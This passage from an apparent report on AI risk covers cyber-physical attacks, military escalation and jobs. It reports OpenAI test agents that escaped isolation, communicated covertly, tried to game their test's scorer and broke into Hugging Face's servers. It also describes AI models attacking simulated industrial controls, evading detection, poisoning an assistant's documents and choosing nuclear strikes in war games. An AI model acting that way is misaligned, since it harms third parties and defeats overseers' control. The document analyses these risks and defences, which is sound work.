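For now, the evidence favours hardening society. The one large laboratory trial found that AI gave novices a modest benefit at most. Many of the defences would also work against natural diseases, so governments would have good reason to fund them even if AI gave attackers no help. Gigi Gronvall of Johns Hopkins University, quoted by 王, calls DNA screening necessary but wants more spent on vaccines and hospital preparedness, whatever the origin of the next pandemic.

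The case is weaker than it was in 2025, because the models have improved a great deal while the defences have improved slowly. Mirror life is an exception, since nobody should count on surviving it. This evidence gives little support to the gradual view, though health agencies that let their experts go because AI had been reliable could be badly prepared for a disease that was new to it.

A repeat of the trial with current models would be the most useful new evidence. Researchers would need more than 300 people in each group, about four times as many as Hong and colleagues had, for an 80% chance of detecting a doubling of the 6.6% completion rate. The view that defence can't keep up would gain support if the AI group finished several times as often as the other group, or if a similar trial found that AI let biologists with ordinary training do work that now takes a specialist team. Governments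 would then have a much stronger case for restricting the most capable biological models, at least until screening covered every supplier.

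## The cyber-physical domain: software, power, water and transport

Making a virus takes skilled laboratory work, but an attacker may be able to stop a water pump without any physical work, because a computer controls the pump. The attacker needs access to that computer and some specialised knowledge, and AI can help with both.

### How a software failure becomes a physical one

In a modern water plant, small industrial computers called programmable logic controllers open the valves and run the pumps. Operators monitor and control them through software called SCADA (supervisory control and data acquisition). Engineers call these systems operational technology (OT) to distinguish them from the information technology (IT) used in offices.

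Software can cause physical harm if a controller obeys a wrong command, an operator responds sensibly to a false reading, or operators lose their screens and have to stop a working plant. In February 2020, according to Hammer's *The Password Was Still the Factory Default*, ransomware spread from a US gas company's office network into its control network and locked the operators' screens. The ransomware did not affect the controllers, and the operators never lost control, but the company shut down operations.

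How quickly a disruption causes harm depends on how much reserve the system has. A town's water tank may hold hours of supply, but a power grid has to match supply with demand from second to second. A grid can come close to collapse without any software fault, as Texas's did in February 2021.

Office networks and industrial controls differ in ways that matter for defence:

| | Office network | Industrial control system |
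|---|---|---|
| Access | Many staff and outside services, usually with individual accounts | Few users, but often remote logins for operators and equipment makers, sometimes with shared passwords |
| Patching | Often automatic, with a restart overnight | Rare, because the plant must keep running and a bad update could damage it |
| Manual fallback | Paper and telephones, slowly | Turning valves and starting pumps by hand, if enough trained people are nearby |
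| Likely harm | Stolen data and stopped work | Flooding, fire, injury or loss of an essential service |

Thirty years ago, a person had to be inside a water treatment plant to change how it dosed its chemicals. Remote access now lets two people run a plant that used to need six, which saves a small town money but also gives intruders more ways in. In 2024 the US Environmental Protection Agency reported that more than 70% of the water systems it had inspected since the previous September were violating basic cybersecurity requirements. Some had never changed default passwords or had left former employees' accounts open.

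Patching these systems is harder than patching laptops. *SoK* (Thapa, Baruwal Chhetri and colleagues, 2026), a review from Australia's national science agency, lists continuous operation, old equipment and short testing windows among the constraints on operators. Industrial controls can react badly to unexpected traffic, so even a failed attack may stop a plant, according to Yeniçağ's *Yapay zeka saldırı planlarında başarılı hale geldi*.

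Obscurity used to give industrial systems some protection. Attackers needed expertise that was often not worth acquiring, according to security specialists interviewed in *How AI Is Transforming OT Security, Critical Infrastructure Threats* (Alspach, 2026). AI weakens that protection, but it also helps defenders who struggled to find the same expertise.

### Intruders and corrupted suppliers

Exploits in this domain include intrusions, corrupted suppliers, common-mode failures and AI agents acting outside their task. Intrusions have been the most visible. In November 2023, intruders took over a controller at a water station near Aliquippa, Pennsylvania. The controller was connected to the internet and still had its factory password. The operators disconnected it and ran the station by hand. According to a government advisory, a group affiliated with Iran's Revolutionary Guard compromised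 at least 75 controllers of the same make in the United States. In January 2024, other intruders made a water tank in Texas overflow for at least half an hour.

Hammer concludes from official records that no cyberattack has blacked out the US grid, taken control of a gas pipeline or contaminated tap water. But some capable attackers may be waiting. US agencies reported in 2024 that Chinese state hackers had been inside infrastructure networks for at least five years, preparing to disrupt them in a crisis.

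Hackers who compromise a supplier can reach customers who have secured their own networks. In 2020 about 18,000 organisations installed a SolarWinds software update in which hackers had hidden malicious code. The destructive NotPetya malware of 2017 also started with a compromised software update.

AI tools add another point in the supply chain that attackers can corrupt. Thapa and colleagues imagine a grid operator whose AI assistant draws on engineering manuals and notices from equipment makers. If an attacker tampered with one of those documents, the assistant might recommend an unsafe switching action that looks routine, and a tired operator might accept it. The attacker would not have to break into the control system. If many utilities used the same assistant, they could all get the same bad advice.

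### The CrowdStrike outage

Shared software can cause widespread failure without any attacker. On 19 July 2024 the American security company CrowdStrike sent a faulty update to its customers' Windows computers. CrowdStrike's software runs deep inside Windows, so the error crashed whole computers, and many crashed again whenever they restarted.

CrowdStrike withdrew the update after 78 minutes, but by then it had disabled about 8.5 million machines, according to Microsoft. Airlines cancelled thousands of flights, hospitals postponed treatment and some emergency call centres lost their systems. Technicians had to repair many of the computers one at a time, often in person, and CrowdStrike needed about ten days to get 99% of the affected machines back online.

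Those 8.5 million machines were less than 1% of all Windows computers, but many belonged to large organisations that provide essential services. Each organisation had sensibly bought a well-regarded security product, but their combined choices left airlines, hospitals and banks dependent on the same update.

A staged release would have greatly reduced the damage. If CrowdStrike had sent the update to 1% of those machines and waited an hour, the update would have crashed about 85,000 computers and the company could have stopped there. It has since adopted staged releases. But when an update fixes a security flaw, the delay leaves the other 99% of machines exposed for another hour.

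### OpenAI's agents at Hugging Face

In July 2026 OpenAI was testing how well several of its models could exploit software flaws. Each agent was supposed to work alone, without internet access, but about 1,200 of them exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files. Although no human had told them to attack anyone, about 700 joined an attack on Hugging Face, according to *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026). The investigators, two from METR and one from the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, found that the agents were trying to cheat on the test, mainly by learning how its automated scorer worked.

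The agents ran code on dozens of Hugging Face's servers, took full control of one and copied a limited amount of private data, according to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026). Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) reports that the company found no evidence of tampering with its public models or datasets, and that its published software was clean. Tampering could have turned an intrusion at one company into a supply-chain attack on many others.

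Hugging Face detected the intrusion with AI-assisted monitoring and announced it on 16 July. Its staff then used AI to reconstruct the attack from more than 17,000 logged events, which took hours instead of days. They fixed the flaws, rebuilt the compromised machines and replaced the stolen credentials.

OpenAI's own security alert came on 19 July, eight days after its agents began breaking into Hugging Face's servers, and OpenAI linked the alert to the breach the next day. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that the company had missed several earlier signs. An internal team had noticed agents exchanging messages in late May, and on 4 July the agents' activity caused an outage. OpenAI rebuilt the affected system and restarted the tests, but the agents soon found another way to communicate. After the breach, OpenAI isolated the parameters of the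 model mainly responsible and delayed some training.

Hugging Face is a technology company with its own AI experts, who could run a capable model on their own machines. A small water utility might not have noticed the intrusion. Deterrence would not have helped, because the threat of prosecution had no effect on the agents and their owner did not know what the agents were doing.

### From a weak test network to a hardened one

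The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) tests how well AI models can attack simulated networks (cyber ranges). One of these, The Last Ones, simulates a company network that takes 32 steps to capture, from first exploration to full control. AISI estimates that a human expert would need 20 hours. In April 2026 Claude Mythos Preview became the first model to finish, succeeding in 3 of 10 attempts, according to AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities*. It completed an average of 22 of the 32 steps, compared with 16 for the next-best model, Claude Opus 4.6.

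AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* reports that in May a newer version of Mythos Preview succeeded in 6 of 10 attempts and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 in 3. The earlier version of Mythos Preview had also succeeded in 3, but chance could explain the rise. If the two versions were equally good and shared nine successes in 20 attempts, the newer one would get at least six of them about 18% of the time. Results on AISI's shorter tasks also suggest improvement. In February AISI had estimated that the length of those tasks that models could complete was doubling every 4.7 months, and Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 both beat that trend.

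The simulation was much easier than attacking a well-run company. The models started with access to the network, and no defenders were watching. AISI also left out some common security tools and did not penalise models for actions that would have set off alarms.

AISI then spent five months building a harder range, Zero Energy, with no deliberately planted route in. GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra captured it in every run they completed, while GPT-5.6 Sol failed every time, according to Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026). GPT-6.2 Astra's median run took 15.4 hours and cost $168. At that price, an attacker could make one attempt on each of 500 organisations for $84,000.

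This result deserves more weight than the April one, but it has important limits. AISI switched off the models' safeguards and one of Windows' main protections, and a misconfigured router gave the models a better starting position than AISI had intended. The network had automated protection but no security team. Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) therefore warns against treating the result as proof that AI can reliably break into any hardened organisation. But it notes that Zero Energy may be more secure than many real networks, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *UK Security Agencies Warn of Major Shift in AI's Offensive Capabilities*.

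Human monitoring is the most important of the missing defences. In *Assessing GPT-6 Astra*, the testing company Irregular found that the model scored 52% at evading detection, compared with 51% for GPT-5.6 Sol, even though it was better at finding and exploiting flaws. If evasion is improving more slowly than those skills, organisations with alert security teams should keep an advantage for some time. Adding a security team to Zero Energy would test this directly.

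### Tests on industrial controls

AISI's industrial range, Cooling Tower, requires a seven-step attack on a control system. Mythos Preview failed to complete it in April, but got stuck in the office part of the network, so the result was only weak evidence about its ability to attack the controls. The newer version completed it in 3 of 10 attempts in May.

The consultancy Booz Allen ran a more physical test in a laboratory that reproduced a manufacturing plant with real controllers and a robotic arm. The AI models achieved all eight attack objectives, according to Help Net Security's *Frontier AI cleared every OT attack goal Booz Allen set* (2026). In one run, a model went from breaching the perimeter to acting in the control zone in just over 16 minutes. The models had to wait for human approval before moving anything. They relied mostly on default passwords and the equipment's normal functions,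 which a skilled engineer could have used too. AI added speed, since such an attack would normally take several specialists days.

The security company Frenos tested whether ten models could plan attacks on water and power systems. Yeni Şafak's *Study finds AI models plot infrastructure attacks in 90% of attempts* reports that the best three produced workable plans in about 90% of attempts. Yeniçağ puts the rate of complete success much lower, at 17.9% to 31.9%. The models sometimes left out critical steps or assumed access they did not have. A skilled attacker might fill those gaps, but a novice might not notice them. The best open-weight model produced workable plans in only 36.2% of attempts, so the adaptation buffer may be longer for industrial attacks than for general capability.

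Booz Allen and Frenos both sell security services, so they have an interest in alarming results. The evidence from outside the laboratory is less clear. An attacker used AI, mostly Claude, against several Mexican government organisations, and the AI identified a water utility's management software as a possible way into the controls. The security company Dragos found no evidence that the attacker reached the controls.

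Other attacks did cause physical harm in 2026, disrupting water or wastewater utilities in at least seven US states and shutting down a British gas-turbine plant for four days. Investigators have not publicly attributed any of these attacks to AI. Utilities were therefore already poorly protected against human attackers, and AI may let more people attack them.

### The time it takes to install a fix

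AI can help defenders find and repair flaws before attackers use them. In a 2025 contest run by DARPA, a US military research agency, AI systems found 54 deliberately planted flaws and correctly repaired 43 of them, taking an average of 45 minutes to submit a repair. But every organisation that uses the software still has to install each repair.

For the last step, the best-known figure is a little older than the rest. Verizon's 2025 report on data breaches found that organisations took a median of 32 days to fix known flaws in internet-facing equipment, and fully fixed only about 54% of them. The times in the table come from different situations and are not stages of one race, but the contrast is very large:

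| Event | Time | Source |
|---|---|---|
| A model moves from a test plant's perimeter to its control zone | Just over 16 minutes, in one run | Booz Allen, 2026 |
| AI submits a repair for a planted flaw | 45 minutes on average | DARPA, 2025 |
| Agents go from their first working exploit to running commands on Hugging Face's servers | Less than a day | Wijk and colleagues, 2026 |
| A model captures a hardened test network | 15.4 hours, median | AISI, 2026 |
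| Organisations fix a flaw in internet-facing equipment | 32 days, median | Verizon, 2025 |

A simple model shows how much installation speed matters. Suppose half the remaining vulnerable machines receive a fix every *h* days. The fraction still vulnerable after *t* days is

2^(−t/h)

If the number of vulnerable machines halves every 32 days, 98% are still vulnerable after one day and 86% after a week. If it halves every 12 hours, only 25% are vulnerable after a day and almost none after a week. Actual exposure is worse than in the slower case because some owners never install the fix. Releasing a fix can also help attackers, who can compare the old and new versions to find the flaw.

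The NCSC now advises organisations to repair flaws within hours rather than days. This is demanding but possible for a cloud company that controls its own software, but it may be dangerous for a power station, where an untested update could cause the failure it was meant to prevent. The CrowdStrike outage showed the risk of sending any update to every machine at once, however urgent it seems. A supplier could reasonably spend the first hour or two sending the update only to a small sample of machines, and a utility could test updates on spare equipment while keeping the vulnerable system off the internet.

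Kapoor and Narayanan's claim that automated bug-finding favours defenders is therefore most convincing for well-funded companies that update their software centrally. It is much weaker for thousands of small utilities, where an attacker could still get in through an unchanged factory password even if the software had no bugs.

### Defences that work without a patch

seL4, the small core of an operating system, is the best-known program with a mathematical proof that it meets its specification. Its designers completed the main proof, which covers about 8,700 lines of code, in 2009, and the whole project took roughly 20 person-years. In a later DARPA project, professional hackers who had access to one of the computers on an experimental helicopter failed to get past seL4 to the flight controls.

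AI could make such proofs much easier to produce, and they would suit the small, critical programs that keep a turbine within safe limits. But a proof covers only what the specification describes, and it depends on assumptions about the hardware. It would not have stopped Booz Allen's models from using a default password, because the controllers would have been working as designed.

Segmentation divides a network into zones, so that an intruder in the billing system cannot easily reach the pumps. In Booz Allen's tests, segmentation slowed the models or exposed unusual activity, but the models often found another route. One gateway had open connections to 14 industrial devices, including every controller the model had identified, so taking over the gateway gave access to all of them. A local setting on one device blocked a remote command to start a motor. That suggests protecting the most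 dangerous machinery with switches and safety valves that no remote command can override, even if engineers then have to adjust them on site.

Manual operation is the last line of defence, and it worked in Ukraine in December 2015, after hackers cut power to about 225,000 customers. Crews drove to the substations, closed the breakers by hand and restored power within about six hours. US rules require gas pipeline operators to rehearse running their lines manually.

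The weakness of manual operation is staffing. A plant that two people run remotely may need four more to run by hand. A neighbouring town can lend four people if one plant fails, but if 20 plants share a faulty update, they need 80 people at once. The gradual view of AI risk is partly right here, because AI that runs plants more cheaply will tempt owners to cut staff further, and the remaining operators will get less practice. The service could become more reliable on ordinary days while the town lost its ability to cope without the software. Running each plant by hand for one day a year would reveal this loss, and would cost far less than discovering it during an attack.

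## The military domain: escalation, nuclear stability and autonomous weapons

A nuclear missile takes about half an hour to fly between Russia and the United States. Once officers have detected it and checked the signal, a president may have under ten minutes to decide what to do. AI could lengthen that time by helping officers check warnings faster, or shorten it by helping the other side attack faster.

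### Where armed forces are vulnerable

Commanders are most likely to make a terrible mistake when they have to act before anyone can check the information. Let *w* be the time between the first sign of an attack and its arrival, *r* the time a state needs to carry out its response, and *c* the time its officers need to confirm that the attack is real. They can finish checking before they respond only if

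c ≤ w − r

A rival with faster weapons or planning gives a state less warning of an attack. The state can compensate by responding faster, but then its rival gets less warning too.

The warning itself may be false. In September 1983 a Soviet early-warning system reported five American missiles. Stanislav Petrov, the officer on duty, judged it a false alarm, partly because he expected a real attack to involve many more. The system had mistaken sunlight on clouds for launches. AI could make such errors rarer, but an enemy might learn to fool it, or use fake messages to mislead the people who check its warnings.

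How far to trust an alarm depends on how likely an attack was beforehand. Suppose a system detects 99% of real attacks and raises a false alarm one day in a thousand. If the chance of attack on a given day is one in a million, an alarm has only a 0.1% chance of being real. In a crisis, the chance of attack might rise to one in a thousand, and the same alarm would have a 50% chance of being real. If AI made false alarms ten times rarer, that 50% would rise to 91%, but a leader who retaliated after every such alarm would still start a war by mistake about one time in eleven.

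AI could also find weapons that a state needs to keep hidden. Nuclear states put missiles on submarines and mobile launchers so that no surprise attack can destroy them all, and AI can search satellite images for launchers much faster than analysts can. The defender has the advantage here because the attacker has to find almost all the weapons. If an attacker destroys each of 100 launchers with probability 90%, independently of the rest, the chance that none survives is about 1 in 38,000. If the probability for each launcher rises to 99%, that chance is 37%. With ten launchers and a 90% probability for each, it is 35%, so better detection threatens small arsenals first. Submarines should stay safer than launchers on land, since light and radio waves don't travel far through seawater.

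Cheap autonomous weapons, which select and attack targets without a person approving each one, could let small groups do damage that used to require an air force. A coup leader could also use them to carry out orders that soldiers might refuse. Victims may struggle to identify the attacker, so during a crisis between two nuclear powers, an attack by a third party could be mistaken for the start of an attack by the rival.

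### How two cautious states could reach a crisis

Imagine two rivals, North and South, that would both rather avoid a war.

1. North fears South's larger army, so it buys an AI system that plans air strikes faster. South's warning time falls from 60 minutes to 40.
2. South needs 25 minutes to check a warning and 20 to move its missile launchers to safety. It used to have 15 minutes to spare, and now it is 5 minutes short. It therefore orders the launchers to leave at the first alert, while officers are still checking.
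3. North can't tell whether launchers leaving their base are hiding or preparing to fire. It sets its own system to put aircraft on alert whenever they move.
4. One night a faulty sensor sets off an alert in South. The launchers leave, and North's aircraft prepare for take-off.
5. South's officers, ten minutes into their check, see the aircraft. This looks like independent confirmation of an attack, although North is only reacting to South's launchers.
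6. Each government now has evidence that the other is about to strike, and a reason to strike before it loses its own weapons.

Each step up to the fault was a reasonable precaution. The false alarm would have done little harm if South's launchers could have survived an attack where they stood, because the officers could then have taken all 25 minutes, or a whole day. A telephone call at step 5 might also have worked, if North had answered and South had believed it.

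### Simulated crises

In *Escalation Risks from Language Models in Military and Diplomatic Decision-Making*, Rivera, Mukobi and colleagues (2024) put AI agents in charge of eight fictional countries for 14 turns, each representing a day. The agents chose from 27 actions, from diplomatic visits to nuclear strikes. The researchers tested five models, using the same model for all eight countries in each game. The games started with an invasion, a cyberattack or no conflict.

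All five models showed some escalation, and most escalated even in the scenario without a conflict. They tended to start arms races, their escalations were sudden and hard to predict, and in rare cases they used nuclear weapons. But no humans played, so the experiment could not show whether they would have done better.

*Human vs. Machine* (2024), by Max Lamparth and other researchers, compared how national-security experts and language models played the same two-move crisis between the United States and China. The experts and models agreed on about half of the 21 possible actions and differed systematically on the others, in ways that also depended on the model. The models' aggressiveness changed depending on whether they were told to act out a discussion among the players or just state a decision. They also failed to reflect the backgrounds of the people they were supposed to be playing.

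Those models are now obsolete, but Kenneth Payne of King's College London tested newer ones in *AI Arms and Influence* (2026). GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash played the leaders of rival nuclear powers in 21 games. On each turn, both players announced what they intended to do, which could be a lie, and secretly chose one of 30 actions ranging from surrender to all-out nuclear war.

At least one side used tactical (battlefield) nuclear weapons in 95% of the games. No model chose any of the eight concessions among the 30 options. Opponents backed down only 25% of the time when faced with nuclear threats or strikes.

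GPT-5.2 changed most when a game had a deadline. It used tactical nuclear weapons in 17% of its open-ended games and in every game with a time limit:

| Model | Wins without a deadline | Wins with a deadline | Games in which it used tactical nuclear weapons | All-out nuclear strikes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 6 of 6 | 2 of 6 | 86% | None |
| GPT-5.2 | 0 of 4 | 6 of 8 | 64% | 2, both through simulated accidents |
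| Gemini 3 Flash | 1 of 4 | 3 of 8 | 79% | 1, chosen deliberately |

In an accident, the game replaced a player's choice with a more extreme one, and only that player knew the action was unintended. At least one accident happened in 86% of the games. In one game, Claude described a spiral much like the one between North and South and chose to de-escalate. In another, it recognised the spiral but ordered a larger nuclear campaign to avoid looking weak.

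The rules of Payne's game explain part of this. The player who escalated further each turn gained territory, and a big enough lead won the game. All-out nuclear war counted as mutual destruction only if both players chose it on the same turn, so a player could win by striking first. A real leader who struck first would expect retaliation, and perhaps a famine that reached his own country. The models' refusal to concede is therefore weaker evidence about their values than it first appears. Only some scenarios had deadlines, so other features of those scenarios may have made GPT-5.2 more aggressive.

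### Does a game predict the advice a model would give?

Language models are more likely to summarise intelligence or draft options for the people who decide whether to use nuclear weapons than to launch the weapons themselves, which no government has proposed. In *The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark*, Jensen, Reynolds and colleagues (2026) tested something closer to this advisory role by asking eight models to recommend actions in 151 scenarios. The team, from the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS) and Scale AI, asked each question five times and collected about 380,000 answers.

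In the escalation scenarios, the models recommended a nuclear threat or nuclear use in 8% to 23% of answers. Gemini 3.1 Pro chose actual use most often, 1.9% of the time. Small risks add up over a long crisis, even though this rate looks much safer than Payne's results. Payne's games contained about 31 decisions each, counting both sides. If every decision carried an independent 1.9% chance of nuclear use, 45% of games would include it.

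The advice was also unstable, with all five answers agreeing on only 43% of the escalation questions. Adding sentences about a threat to the state's survival and a possible nuclear strike made three models choose nuclear options more often. Seven of the eight models chose nuclear options most often when advising North Korea, though Jensen and colleagues note that such differences between countries may be strategically appropriate.

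A war game is a poor guide to what a particular model would advise in a particular crisis, but it is better at revealing conditions, such as a deadline, that can turn a model's usually cautious advice reckless. Rivera and colleagues expect that real users would give a model goals and history, much as the experiments did, and that busy officials might come to follow its advice with little thought. An official could guard against inconsistent answers by asking the same question several times, but that would not help if the model consistently left out the innocent explanation for a troop movement.

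Researchers have yet to test how AI advice affects officials. They could give experienced officers the same crisis, provide AI advice to a random half of them, and see whether it changed their decisions. If officers overruled aggressive AI advice as readily as they overrule a junior colleague, the simulations would be much less worrying.

### How armed forces use AI now

Armed forces use AI widely for decision support, in which software finds or ranks possible targets and a person decides. In 2025 NATO bought a version of Maven, an American system that combines data from many sensors. The same year, the US Defense Department signed contracts worth up to $200 million each with Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI. In March 2026, during the war with Iran, the head of US Central Command, Admiral Brad Cooper, said AI tools had cut some work from hours or days to seconds. He added that people always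 made the final decision on what to shoot.

That decision may mean little if the person has no time to think. In 2024 Israeli officers told +972 Magazine that they had sometimes spent about 20 seconds on each target suggested by a system called Lavender. The Israeli military disputed the magazine's account. A rule requiring a person to approve every strike would allow a 20-second review, so the time available and the share of suggestions that officers reject are better indicators of human control than the rule is.

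Autonomous attack is less common, and most documented cases are only partly autonomous. In Ukraine, a pilot often picks the target and software steers the drone over the last stretch, where jamming would cut the radio link. Kateryna Bondar of CSIS reported in 2025 that autonomous navigation raised the share of drones reaching their targets from 10–20% to 70–80%. There is much less public evidence of weapons choosing human targets by themselves. A United Nations panel suggested in 2021 that drones might have done so in Libya, but did not make clear whether they were operating autonomously.

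One Ukrainian operation shows how cheap drones could affect nuclear stability. In June 2025 Ukraine's security service smuggled 117 drones into Russia in trucks and attacked air bases that housed long-range bombers, including types that can carry nuclear weapons. American officials estimated that the drones hit up to 20 aircraft, about half the number Ukraine claimed. Pilots controlled the drones, but Ukraine said software could take over if the signal failed. Russia still had its submarines and land-based missiles, but a country whose only nuclear forces were a few bombers might have concluded that it was losing its deterrent.

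Defenders are adapting quickly to drones. Firing a $4 million Patriot missile at a drone that costs tens of thousands of dollars means spending far more than the attacker, so Ukraine has built interceptor drones for a few thousand dollars each. This supports the case for hardening against frequent attacks, but nuclear crises are too rare for defenders to learn from them in the same way.

### Human control and survivable forces

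Seven of the nine nuclear-armed states, all but Israel and North Korea, have said in some form that people will keep control of decisions to use nuclear weapons, according to Jensen and colleagues. Joe Biden and Xi Jinping jointly affirmed this principle in November 2024.

Donald Trump and Xi may since have gone further. After they met in Shenzhen on 19 November 2026, US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said they had agreed that no major military operation should begin without human involvement, according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026). The Chinese account in Global Times' *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-US relations* (2026) is vaguer, reporting that Xi called for AI to remain under human control without mentioning military operations.

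Such promises are worth having, but neither side can easily check the other's software, and "major" is open to interpretation. States may also have a reason to give up control. Payne cites experiments by Schwartz and Horowitz suggesting that a nuclear threat backed by an automated system can be more believable because people have less power to stop it.

Survivable forces are a more reliable protection because they don't depend on trusting the enemy. A state that knows some of its submarines will survive any attack can let its officers finish checking a warning, and can even wait to see whether the missiles arrive. Decoys, frequent movement and backup communications offer similar protection to land-based launchers. AI will probably make these launchers harder to hide, so states with small arsenals will need to spend more on such measures. Some may instead build more weapons or plan to launch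 sooner, which would make their neighbours less safe.

### Hotlines and the US-China channel

During the Cuban Missile Crisis of 1962, American officials needed almost 12 hours to receive and decode one long message from the Soviet leader. The United States and the Soviet Union set up a direct line the next year. Such a line helps only if the other side answers, and in February 2023, after an American fighter shot down a Chinese balloon, China's defence minister declined a call from his American counterpart.

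The United States and China are planning a communication channel for AI incidents. They agreed in May 2026 to hold talks on AI, and the White House announced the channel on 25 September, according to Khaleej Times' *US, China to set up 'communication channel' for AI incidents* (2026). The White House gave no starting date and did not define which incidents would count or what the two sides would share, according to InfoCom's *ΗΠΑ και Κίνα συμφώνησαν σε κανάλι επικοινωνίας για περιστατικά ΤΝ* (2026). On 10 November Bessent still described the channel as something the two sides had agreed to establish, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026).

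The AsiaOne and Global Times reports on the Shenzhen summit do not mention the channel opening. Trump and Xi plan to meet again in Miami in mid-December. Meanwhile, new American restrictions on AI chips have strained relations, and China has objected to the restrictions.

In *Establishing a U.S.-China AI Risk and Incident Dialogue*, Godek and Elmgren recommend copying some features of the Military Maritime Consultative Agreement, under which the two countries' navies and air forces discuss dangerous encounters. They think such talks last when meetings are regular, the subject is narrow and both sides get something useful from them. The precedent is only partly encouraging, because China suspended the maritime talks in 2022 over a senior American politician's visit to Taiwan, and they resumed only in 2024.

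An AI incident channel between governments could be most useful when an agent breaks into another country's systems without anyone having ordered it to. To the victim, this would look like a state attack. A message saying it was an accident would help, but a government that had ordered the attack would send the same message. The sender would therefore have to share evidence, such as the agent's logs, and visibly shut the agent down. Melanie Sisson of the Brookings Institution says in VOA's *US, China plan AI incident channel* that if the agent had reached nuclear command systems, the warning should go quickly to the leaders of both countries.

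Paul Triolo, a specialist on Chinese technology policy, told VOA that both governments would first have to require their AI companies to report serious incidents, and then agree on when to notify each other. If OpenAI's agents had broken into a Chinese military network instead of Hugging Face, and the company had taken as long to notice, Washington might have been unable to notify Beijing for more than a week.

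## The socio-economic domain: jobs, finance and dependence on a few suppliers

In an ordinary month, about five million Americans leave or lose a job, and roughly as many start one. An economy can absorb a lot of change if people find new work as fast as old jobs disappear.

Let *f* be the share of the workforce whose occupations disappear each year, and *d* the number of years each person needs to retrain and find another job. The share out of work for this reason at any time is about

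u = f × d

If 1% of workers lose their occupation each year and need six months to find another, 0.5% are searching at any given time, which few other people would notice. If AI raises the annual loss to 4%, and the search takes two years because similar jobs are disappearing too, the share rises to 8%, on top of ordinary unemployment.

Finance is vulnerable when many firms act on similar models and sell at the same time. When many services depend on a few AI companies, one company's failure can stop many of them, and income is concentrated in those companies even when nothing fails. AI can also make fraud profitable against people who used to be too poor or too careful to be worth cheating. If an attempt costs a criminal $20 of effort and a success brings in $2,000, one target in 100 has to fall for it for the criminal to break even. If AI cuts the cost to two cents, the criminal breaks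 even when one target in 100,000 falls for it.

Banks can often stop a fraudulent payment if they have a reason to look for it. Since October 2024 British banks have had to reimburse most people whom criminals trick into sending money, up to £85,000, with the sending and receiving banks sharing the cost. AI agents that pay on a customer's behalf will complicate reimbursement. *Agents of change* (Breeden, 2026), a speech by the Bank of England's deputy governor for financial stability, lists consent and liability for fraudulent payments among the unsettled problems. A trick that fools one popular shopping agent might be used against everyone who relies on it.

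### Fewer first jobs

The best-known evidence that AI is already affecting employment is *Canaries in the Coal Mine?* (Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen, 2026). It uses records from the payroll company ADP, covering 3.5 to 5 million workers a month at firms that stayed in the data from January 2021 to June 2026, and ranks occupations by how many of their tasks language models could do or speed up.

Between November 2022, when OpenAI released ChatGPT, and June 2026, employment of 22- to 25-year-olds fell 11% in the two fifths of occupations most exposed to AI and grew 10% in the other three fifths. Young workers' employment in the exposed occupations was therefore 19% lower than if it had kept pace with the rest (0.89 ÷ 1.10 ≈ 0.81). A year earlier, the gap was 15%. Experienced workers showed no comparable gap, and total employment in the sample grew about 6%.

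Firms caused the gap mainly by hiring fewer beginners rather than by dismissing more people. The missing jobs amount to little more than 1% of employment in the sample, because workers of this age make up less than a tenth of it and only 57% of them started in exposed occupations.

How much of the gap remains depends on what else the comparison takes into account. The table compares young workers' employment in the most and least exposed fifths of occupations, at firms with records going back to 2018:

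| Characteristics of the occupation taken into account | Gap in employment growth |
|---|---|
| None | 18 percentage points |
| Sensitivity to interest rates | 18 |
| Remote work | 15 |
| Share of workers with a degree | 9 |
| All three | 8 |

With all three, the 95% interval runs from a 19-point shortfall to a 3-point advantage, so chance could explain the remaining gap. Education makes the most difference, but its effect is hard to interpret. Jobs for graduates might be doing badly for reasons unrelated to AI, or AI might be replacing the kind of knowledge people acquire at university. Brynjolfsson and colleagues call their findings descriptive and do not claim to have shown that AI caused the gap.

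Remote work is the main alternative to AI as an explanation for the fall in junior hiring. Lambert and Schindler (2026), in *The Broken Ladder*, studied 243 million new hires and 407 million job advertisements in the United States, Britain, Canada and Australia from 2017 to 2025. The occupations most exposed to AI are largely the ones people can do from home, so a study that looks at only one factor can easily attribute the other's effect to it. When Lambert and Schindler analysed the two separately, high exposure to either predicted a fall of around 5 percentage points in the junior share of new hires by 2025. When they analysed them together, the effect of remote work remained, but the effect of AI shrank sharply and was often indistinguishable from zero.

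They suggest that beginners are harder to supervise and learn more slowly when working remotely, which makes them a worse investment for an employer. The timing fits this explanation. *Remote work containerized the office, paving the way for AI*, an essay on their findings, points out that the junior share of hires was already about 5 points below its 2019 level when OpenAI released ChatGPT.

But remote work doesn't explain everything in the payroll data. When Brynjolfsson and colleagues adjusted for remote work using Lambert and Schindler's own measure, the gap shrank only from 18 points to 15. Young people's employment also fell in occupations where people mostly use Anthropic's Claude to automate tasks, but not where they mostly use it to assist their own work. Remote work would not obviously produce that pattern. The two studies also cover different periods. Lambert and Schindler's data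 end in 2025, so they could not have detected an effect that began in 2026, and they say their results don't rule out large effects of AI on work.

*The Early Impacts of AI on Employment among Recent College Graduates* (Fairlie and Wu, 2026) found no spike in unemployment among recent US graduates in the summer of 2026, which suggests that AI had not suddenly cut off entry-level hiring. The study used a monthly household survey to compare 22- to 25-year-olds with bachelor's degrees in June, July and August with graduates of the same age in earlier summers. Their unemployment also did not rise significantly compared with that of older graduates or young people without degrees. Counting graduates who wanted a job but had stopped looking, or hadn't started, added nearly two percentage points to the rate but did not change the conclusion.

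The survey includes relatively few recent graduates, so it could miss a modest rise. The unemployment rate also leaves out graduates who settled for worse jobs. However, the share of recent graduates in jobs that don't usually require a degree was about 42% in June 2026, slightly lower than the previous November, according to Federal Reserve Bank of New York figures in UA.News' *42% of recent US graduates work in jobs not requiring a degree*.

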